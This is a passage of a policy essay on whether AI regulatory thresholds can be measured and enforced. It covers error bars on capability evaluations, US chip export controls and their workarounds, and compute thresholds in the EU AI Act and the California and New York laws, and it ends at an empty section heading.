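# Whether capability thresholds in AI regulation can be measured and enforced

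## What a threshold must do to work as a legal test

AI laws often depend on a number or a comparison. US export controls limit the speed of the AI chips that companies may ship to some countries without a licence. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers who use more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) to train a model. In 2026 US legislators introduced bills to ban superintelligence, which they variously describe as AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks.

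Each of these lines is a threshold, and a company or system that crosses it faces a duty, a licence requirement or a ban. A capability threshold refers to what an AI system can do, rather than to the chips and computation used to make it. Regulators and courts can apply a threshold only if someone can establish, with evidence that survives a challenge, which side of it a system is on. This is routine for a blood-alcohol limit but an open problem for "exceeds human ability".

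### Why rules draw lines

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which officials compare some quantity with a fixed value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common outside AI. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with revenue under $500,000 a year are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties. As the report notes, risk mostly rises continuously, whereas a threshold changes a firm's duties all at once. Legislators accept this mismatch because a fixed line lets firms know in advance whether a law covers them and spares small firms duties they could not afford.

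The quantity in the rule is also usually a proxy, something easier to measure than what legislators care about. Some proxies are closely tied to the harm. US law caps lead in children's products at 100 parts per million, for example, and lead is itself the poison. In AI the link is less direct. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats training compute, the total computation used to train a model, as a proxy for the model's capabilities, and the capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk. How much harm follows also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) is more critical, arguing that compute thresholds favour whatever inspectors can check at ports and in data centres and ignore intent and context of use.

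### Inputs, performance and comparison with people

Some AI rules set a threshold on an input, such as the speed of a chip or the amount of training compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which is a large practical advantage. Other rules use measured performance, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks that a model completes. Such a score is more closely related to the harm, but developers can't measure it until the model exists.

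The third kind of threshold compares the system with people. It sounds the most natural of the three, but testers must measure the people as well as the system. A threshold of "better than human experts" is incomplete until it specifies which people, with what skill, tools, time and motivation. Otherwise, two testers could both follow the statute and reach opposite answers by hiring different people. Costa (2026), in the single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, adds that testers should give people and machines matching tools and time, keep repeated observations, and record whom they excluded.

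### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm directly. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The UK nuclear regulator regards a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two limits like these, and between them operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

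Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle but work less well as a test for now. There is little accident data for estimating AI risk. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them, so neither can make the estimate alone. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to estimate low. They advise using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds. This is sensible, but setting each capability threshold still requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and older industries disagree about that too. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and jurisdictions.

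### Five questions for any threshold

Whether a particular line can serve as a legal test comes down to five questions.

1. Does the rule define the quantity closely enough for someone to measure it?
2. Would two competent testers get the same result?
3. Is the error small compared with the distance between the result and the line?
4. Can the authority get the measurement before the harm happens?
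5. Can a party stay under the line while doing what legislators meant to stop?

Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend checking when a quantity first becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Definition and repeatability are closely linked. On Costa's account, a test score depends on the model, the test and its version, the prompting, the computing budget, the judge who marks the answers, and the date. Replacing one AI judge with another can change the marks on the same answers. Even when all these conditions are fixed, a model's score can vary between runs by more than the published gap between two models (Chandrahas, 2026, *evalci*). Measurements of physical quantities have agreed procedures for handling such variation. For AI, consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark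 Evaluations*, a 2026 notice in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance for such tests.

### How much error a test can carry

Suppose a statute covers any system that can complete more than 50% of the tasks of a certain type. A tester draws 200 such tasks, and the system completes 108 of them, or 54%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger stock of similar ones, so the score is an estimate with a measurement error. For pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share passed and n is the number of tasks. In this example it is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 47% to 61%. Because this interval includes the 50% threshold, the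 test cannot show whether the system exceeds it.

The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. Narrowing the interval to 4 points either side, the distance between this score and the line, takes about 600 tasks. A score of 51%, one point from the line, would take about 9,600. No fixed number of tasks is therefore enough for every system, and the hardest to classify are those nearest the line, where developers who want to avoid the duty have good reason to stop.

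This arithmetic assumes that the tasks are independent. When several questions concern the same passage or problem, the standard error is larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times the simple one. An increase of that size would widen the interval in the example to roughly 33% to 75%. Underestimating the standard error seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

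Running each task several times removes some of the noise and takes less work than writing new tasks. In an illustration where Miller assumes task difficulty is evenly spread, four runs per task halve the variance, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. On that assumption, 200 tasks run repeatedly could at best give a score as precise as 600 tasks run once each.

Legislators can also shrink the error by choosing a narrower quantity to measure. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The interval for the second is wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A statute that named one fixed test would avoid that extra error, but it would regulate performance on that test, and developers could prepare for it.

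A threshold defined by comparison with people is also subject to sampling error in the human group. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and language model reasoning, has 37 questions and used five human participants. Its best estimate put OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. After accounting for the choice of questions, the choice of humans and the variation between runs, the evidence supported only a claim of the 86th percentile or higher, at 95% confidence. That result could not have established, at the same confidence level, whether GPT-5 had crossed a legal threshold set at the 95th percentile.

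### Failed tests, late tests and ways round

Statistical analysis cannot correct for a test that failed to elicit the ability in question. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, more attempts or more computing time. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, but a failure shows only that it did not do so in that set-up. Costa notes that scores under a fixed computing budget can understate a system's ability, or even change the order in which systems rank. A regulator can therefore often prove that a system is over a capability threshold, while a developer can at most show that serious efforts to get it over the threshold failed. Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious those efforts were, and a developer that tests its own model gains nothing by trying harder.

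A high score can also mislead if the model saw the questions during training. For this reason, a testing programme that NIST announced in July 2026 keeps its data hidden from developers, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. Developers can submit models to the programme, but it helps an authority only with the models submitted.

Timing is also a difficulty, because training compute can trigger a duty before a model exists, while capability results come after training and evidence of wider impact comes only after release. Rules also fail when the regulated company alone decides whether it is covered. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI rule that left this decision to companies, few of which ever declared themselves covered. Outsiders often cannot check whether a company is right. Of 27 closed AI systems that Costa selected, 19 had no public estimate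 of training compute.

Developers may also try to avoid a threshold. Goodhart's Law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier ability below a training-compute line. They include fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computation when the model answers instead of when it learns. None of the four requires a false report. *Beyond Training* concludes that compute lines remain useful as a first screen but cannot govern what happens after training.

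### Conclusive tests and presumptions

A legal threshold can be conclusive, so that crossing it settles the matter, or it can create a rebuttable presumption, so that crossing it counts as proof until the regulated party shows otherwise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the EU's 10^25 FLOP line as the second kind, marking models that "presumptively" have high-impact capabilities. The choice matters most where measurement is weak, because it determines who loses when the evidence is unclear.

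In the 200-task example, a regulator that must prove at the 95% level that a system's true pass rate is over 50% needs at least 114 passes. A developer that must prove the rate is under 50% needs 86 or fewer. Between 87 and 113 passes, neither side can prove its case, so whichever has the burden of proof loses. For a poor proxy such as compute, a rebuttable presumption seems fairer, provided the means of rebuttal are reliable. If a company rebuts it by showing that its system failed a capability test, the same problems with elicitation arise.

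### What experts ask of a threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the largest body of expert opinion on these matters. In autumn 2024, 166 of the 379 people invited took part, scoring 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement with the most support was that external actors should be able to verify a threshold (1.56). Respondents also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47, defined in the survey as frequently updated), enforceable (1.46), justified (1.42) and explicit about uncertainty (1.38).

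They cared much less whether a threshold was quantitative (0.62), and almost a third were neutral. Some thresholds work without a number. Schuett and colleagues reproduce prohibitions from a 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists. One would bar AI systems from copying themselves without human approval, which an inspector could judge with a yes or no. Another would bar systems that "substantially increase" the ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors would disagree about what counts as "substantially" until someone attached a figure to it.

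The same respondents agreed that the limits of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21), and that conflicts of interest can distort how thresholds are set (1.54). Schuett and colleagues warn that they did not ask whether thresholds are the right instrument, and that respondents may have interpreted "enforceable" differently. Respondents disagreed most about training compute. Those from the private sector leaned slightly against using it even to identify systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79).

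## US export controls on AI chips

The US was limiting exports by computing speed in the early 1990s, long before the rules concerned AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, now sets the limits, and companies need a BIS licence to sell faster products to controlled countries. Engineers can measure speed, so these controls show how well a threshold works when measurement is not the main difficulty.

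### Computer controls from the 1990s

In the 1990s, officials rated computers by their theoretical peak speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained that a higher figure meant more raw speed but did not show how well a computer would run a particular application.

The US raised its performance limits for computer exports repeatedly between 1993 and 2002. In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In January 1996 it raised the level below which most exports needed no licence from 1,500 to 2,000 and sorted countries into four tiers with different limits. *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), published by the Bureau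 of Export Administration (later renamed BIS), raised the second tier's limit from 10,000 to 20,000 MTOPS and the limit for civilian buyers in the more tightly controlled third tier from 7,000 to 12,300. GAO reported that the President set the limit for destinations such as China and Russia at 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. It also reported that the President raised this limit from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002, almost seven times the level set 17 months earlier.

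Officials raised the limit because companies sold computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS so widely that this was "a realistic and enforceable control level", as they explained in the Federal Register (2000), the government's official journal. They based the limit on what they could still control, which may differ from the speed at which a computer becomes useful to a weapons designer.

Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* pointed out that a high-performance computer may be a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers. Each machine could be well under the limit.

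The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, following a December 2005 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on goods with military uses. The new formula adds up the 64-bit floating-point operations each processor can do per second, weighted by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. Counting 64-bit operations suits the simulations that scientists and weapons laboratories run, because those simulations need numbers with many digits.

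Officials had to keep raising this limit as well, for example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* rule of 2016. The larger problem was that adjusted peak performance leaves out 16-bit and 8-bit operations, which give AI chips most of their speed because neural networks work well with low-precision numbers. A chip that did only 16-bit arithmetic would score zero, however quickly it could train a model.

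### The limits of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced limits written for AI chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both a speed threshold and a bandwidth threshold. Its speed, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Its bandwidth, the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Bandwidth matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep passing results to each other.

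Both figures closely match Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI data centres. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% over the speed limit. Its links to other chips carry exactly 600 GB/s.

The rule covered only chips that reached both figures, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering either one. It made the A800, an A100 with links slowed to 400 GB/s, and sold it in China without a licence. It then slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, to make the H800 for China. The H800 kept the H100's full speed of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a speed figure of 15,832 (989.5 × 16). For about seven months in 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip with more than three times the rule's speed threshold. Slower links make training harder, but engineers can write software that sends less data between chips.

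### Total processing performance and performance density

The rules of October 2023 closed this route. In the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, they "reinforce" the 2022 controls on China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. BIS dropped the bandwidth condition and gave the speed figure a formal name, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

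A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Manufacturers' published speeds already count both, so in practice TPP is the published speed times the bit length. Multiplying by bit length keeps the result similar across number formats. An H100, for example, does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is 15,832 in either format (1,979 × 8 for 8-bit). The formula leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which Nvidia's advertised figures often include.

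Under the 2023 rule, any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed an export licence. The rule covered the A800 and the H800, regardless of the speed of their links to other chips.

A limit on TPP alone would have left the same loophole as the clusters of the 1990s. A company could divide one fast chip into several small ones, each under 4,800, for the buyer to join together. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres and is high for small, fast chips. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if their density was 5.92 or more.

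A lower band covered chips just short of these thresholds, with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of these chips had to notify BIS, which could then require a licence.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside even the lower band. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, or 32 points below 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9, which is below 3.2.

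The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads from memory faster, at about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. A trained model must read its parameters from memory for each new word or part of a word it produces, and this often limits its speed. The H20 was therefore weak for training large models but good for running them. TPP does not include memory, so the rule did not distinguish between these two uses.

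In April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. They imposed the requirement on Nvidia directly, without changing the published limits, and also applied it to other chips that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences, and in August the administration agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. These steps let officials respond to a redesigned chip without rewriting the rule. They also removed much of the certainty that fixed limits give companies, since Nvidia had stayed within every published limit and still needed permission.

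### The rule of 15 January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved customers in China. The H200's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's and the same as the H800's. BIS had stopped sales of the H800 to China in 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence to send such chips to China, but officials no longer presume that they will refuse every application. They now consider each case on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. They still presume refusal if the chip reaches either figure.

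The rule names two chips as examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X does about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,300 × 16 = 20,800, about 1% under the limit. Its memory bandwidth, about 6,000 GB/s, is 8% under its own limit. BIS set these 2026 limits just above a product it was prepared to let through, whereas it had set its 2022 speed limit just below a product it wanted to stop.

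| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 4,992 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
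| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The 2026 rule has two conditions that make it harder to design a chip to fit the threshold. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which excludes later designs. The exporter must also show that the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau is no more than half of the total TPP sold to US customers for use in the United States. A chip made only for China, as the A800, H800 and H20 were, has no US sales and so cannot meet the second condition.

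The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. It must rule out military end users, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list certain foreign users who will have remote access.

An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It checks that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. It may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

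Testing in the United States could also raise tariff revenue. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a legal commentary, chips imported for the test would presumably be subject to a 25% tariff that took effect the same day as the rule.

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) cites a House Foreign Affairs Committee report for these figures. The approved sales, which may not have gone through, included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the US Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

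An application to export chips below the threshold therefore only qualifies for review, and officials decide whether to approve it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. A BIS spokesperson told the Associated Press that the rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants and that the bureau has been open with Congress about its approvals and rejections.

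The trade stopped for other reasons. On 17 November Nvidia said, without explanation, that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China also required permission for the chips to enter the mainland, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting for it in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

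### Measuring a chip

Measurement is nearly a solved problem. TPP is a theoretical peak, which an engineer can calculate from the number of arithmetic units on the chip, what each does per clock cycle, and the clock speed. An engineer can calculate memory bandwidth from the design in a similar way, and find the chip's area by measuring its sides. Two competent laboratories should get the same results, and they can do this before the chip is exported.

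Sampling adds little error. If a laboratory tests 300 randomly chosen chips from a large shipment and all are within the stated figures, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the shipment exceed them. Chips of one model also vary far less than the tasks in an AI test.

A margin of 1% requires exact figures. If the MI325X's published speed of 1,300 were rounded to the nearest hundred, the true value could be anywhere from 1,250 to 1,350. The TPP would then be between 20,000 and 21,600, and the published figure could not show whether the chip was above or below 21,000. BIS requires exporters to supply the exact specification, which removes this uncertainty, and to explain any change since the model first went on sale.

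How well TPP measures a chip's value for AI is less clear. The H800 and the H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has faster links to other chips and more memory, so it is better for both training and running large models. With each revision of the rules, BIS has covered something the previous version left out, adding performance density in 2023 and memory bandwidth in 2026. Chip designers will presumably find other ways to improve performance without changing these numbers.

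TPP also measures only a single chip, so it doesn't limit a buyer's total computing power, which depends on how many chips the buyer gets. The only part of the January rule that limits this total is the cap on sales to China, which rises as US sales rise.

### Smuggling and remote access

Export rules on chips also depend on knowing where the chips go. A laboratory can certify a chip's speed before export, but that does not show whether a buyer in a third country later resells it. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips for companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. To enforce these rules, officials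 have to trace owners, shipments and resales, and a more accurate measure of speed would not help them do so. The proposals for tracking chips under a treaty would require the same work.

Chinese companies could also use the chips without owning them. After October 2023, a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips anywhere, but it appeared free to rent time on them in data centres abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's own advice that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

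The November rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, sets a new threshold for renting. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre that will provide a total TPP of more than 12,000,000 to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 758 H200 chips, each with a TPP of 15,832. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. Recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt.

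The drafters anticipated that operators might split up their capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and work as a unit. A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model, which needs fast links between all the chips, but well for running many copies of a finished one.

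The 12,000,000 figure limits the rate of computing but not its duration. At full 16-bit speed, 758 H200s would take about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for training compute. Actual training would take longer because it runs below the theoretical peak, but a customer under the limit could still do a great deal of computing given enough time.

It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate chip rental. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority from Congress. Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the rule. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited exporting chips to third countries to rent them to Chinese companies, a position National Law Review describes as retroactive. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier data centres contestable. If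 data-centre operators challenge the rule, a court would probably focus on whether selling computing time counts as an export and spend little time on how to calculate TPP.

The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" in federal documents. The term does not refer here to AI that exceeds human ability. The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some trained models that the government never enforced. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so the agency may still change the threshold. The separate January rule still governs H200 sales, and on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips were needed.

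### Hardware limits and capability tests

*The LLM Mirage*, by Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argues for replacing this kind of control with one based on what AI systems can do. It points to dangerous systems that need very little computing power, such as the small models that Ukraine's military runs on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers. These models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, and the computers are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. If the H200 comparison is in TPP, a Jetson scores about 1,100, below the lowest threshold in the 2023 rule. Any limit low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of ordinary electronics.

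Gupta and Reddie also note that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with the export rules. DeepSeek reported using H800s, which were legal only because the 2022 rule restricted chips that met both of two conditions, and Nvidia needed to avoid just one. This shows that BIS set the limit badly, but not whether a stricter limit would have held DeepSeek back.

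Another criticism is that officials move the limits for reasons unrelated to the danger. Gupta and Reddie argue that the US has never settled on a definition of the harm it wants to prevent, so nobody had to show that the H200 had become less dangerous before the administration allowed its sale, and the debate was about competitiveness and revenue. The history supports them. In the 1990s officials raised the limits as the computer market grew, and the 2026 rule contains detailed protections for US supply but no estimate of what a Chinese military laboratory could do with 100,000 H200s.

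One proposal defines AI weaponization as the intentional use, or the "objective immediate capability", of an AI system to cause harm or create an asymmetric advantage in conflict. Regulators would measure this with live tests that cover data, algorithms and computing power. This definition is more closely tied to harm than total processing performance (TPP) is, but would be much harder to apply. Almost any useful software might give an army some advantage, and two testers could easily disagree about whether a particular system did.

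The case for hardware limits is practical. Ben Buchanan, whose account of AI as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power influenced US policy, argued that advanced chips give the United States lasting leverage because few places make them and officials can control their export. Gupta and Reddie accept that officials can easily count, license and inspect chips, and that scaling research has linked more computing power to better general-purpose models. Chinese demand is also evidence that the restricted chips are valuable. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad when they could not buy them.

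A stronger argument for hardware limits is that BIS must decide whether to restrict a chip before the buyer has used it, when there is no model to test. Afterwards, a developer in China has no reason to let US officials examine its models, and any test it did allow might not elicit everything the models can do. A capability test could apply to models that US companies export, or to those that foreign customers train in data centres whose operators have to cooperate.

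The two sides also disagree about what the controls are for. A limit on chip speed is a poor way to keep particular weapons out of an army's hands, because much of the relevant software runs on cheap hardware. Chip speed is a reasonable proxy if the aim is to slow a rival's development of the largest models, although the total number of chips matters at least as much. Gupta and Reddie would use their tests partly to justify changes to export thresholds, so the two approaches could be combined. Officials could keep enforcing a limit in TPP and set it using evidence about what models can do with a given amount of computing power.

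## Training-compute thresholds in the EU and the US states

The export rules measure how fast a chip works. Laws on AI models mostly count the total number of operations in a training run, regardless of the chip or the length of the run. Training on 1,000 chips for 100 days takes about as many operations as training on 10,000 of the same chips for 10 days, so the law treats the two runs alike.

### Why legislators count operations

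During training, a language model processes text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improved predictably as developers increased the number of parameters and the amounts of text and computation together. Legislators could therefore use training computation as a rough guide to identify the most capable models.

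The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives a practical reason as well. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. For many large language models the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 arises because the model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. The Austrian regulator puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. By the formula, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion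 tokens.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and uses it because it could not draw up a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This lower threshold is only an indication, so a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count as general-purpose if it can do nothing else well.

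The Commission also raised this threshold tenfold before it took effect. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, gives the consultation draft's figure as 10^22. The Commission made the change after deciding that several small models among its reference examples were academic or non-profit research projects and did not represent the market.

### The EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP

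The AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this figure was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing.

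A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers allocate chips before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, including any it adds after release.

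The developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. Safeguards don't count as evidence, because the Commission considers a dangerous model dangerous even if its safeguards are good. The duties still apply while officials consider the argument. If they accept it, the duties end, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

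The Commission can also designate a model under 10^25 FLOP as part of the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A developer can ask for a review of the designation after six months.

The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. The threshold was still 10^25 in the wording in force on 27 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Article 51* web page.

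Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, the level of ability it describes rises as the field advances. A model could meet it in 2024 and fall well short in 2026 while remaining just as able to help someone write malware. Officials reason that society may adapt to abilities that have become common. This is less convincing for dangers such as biological weapons, where adaptation is slow.

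### The 10^26 thresholds in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. It also covered companies that rent out very large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the threshold for these clusters as more than 10^20 operations per second together with fast networking. About 100,000 H100 chips running at peak speed would reach this rate and could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

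California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above that threshold, so a developer's duties can begin before training ends. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have further duties, such as publishing the capability thresholds they set for themselves.

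New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally used different tests. The version the governor signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. According to a commentary on JD Supra, it also covered models made by distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

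Legislators then amended the act in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the current definition as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them.

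Revenue is easier to establish in court than compute, because companies keep audited accounts. But revenue has little to do with danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train the world's most capable model and still escape the heavier duties. The revenue test protects small firms from the cost of compliance, but politics also influenced it. The California State Assembly's committee analysis describes raising the revenue threshold, and removing a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, as changes "to address opposition concerns".

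California legislators expected the bill's scope to need revision. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise them on how to redefine it, according to a California Legislature analysis.

### What counts towards the total

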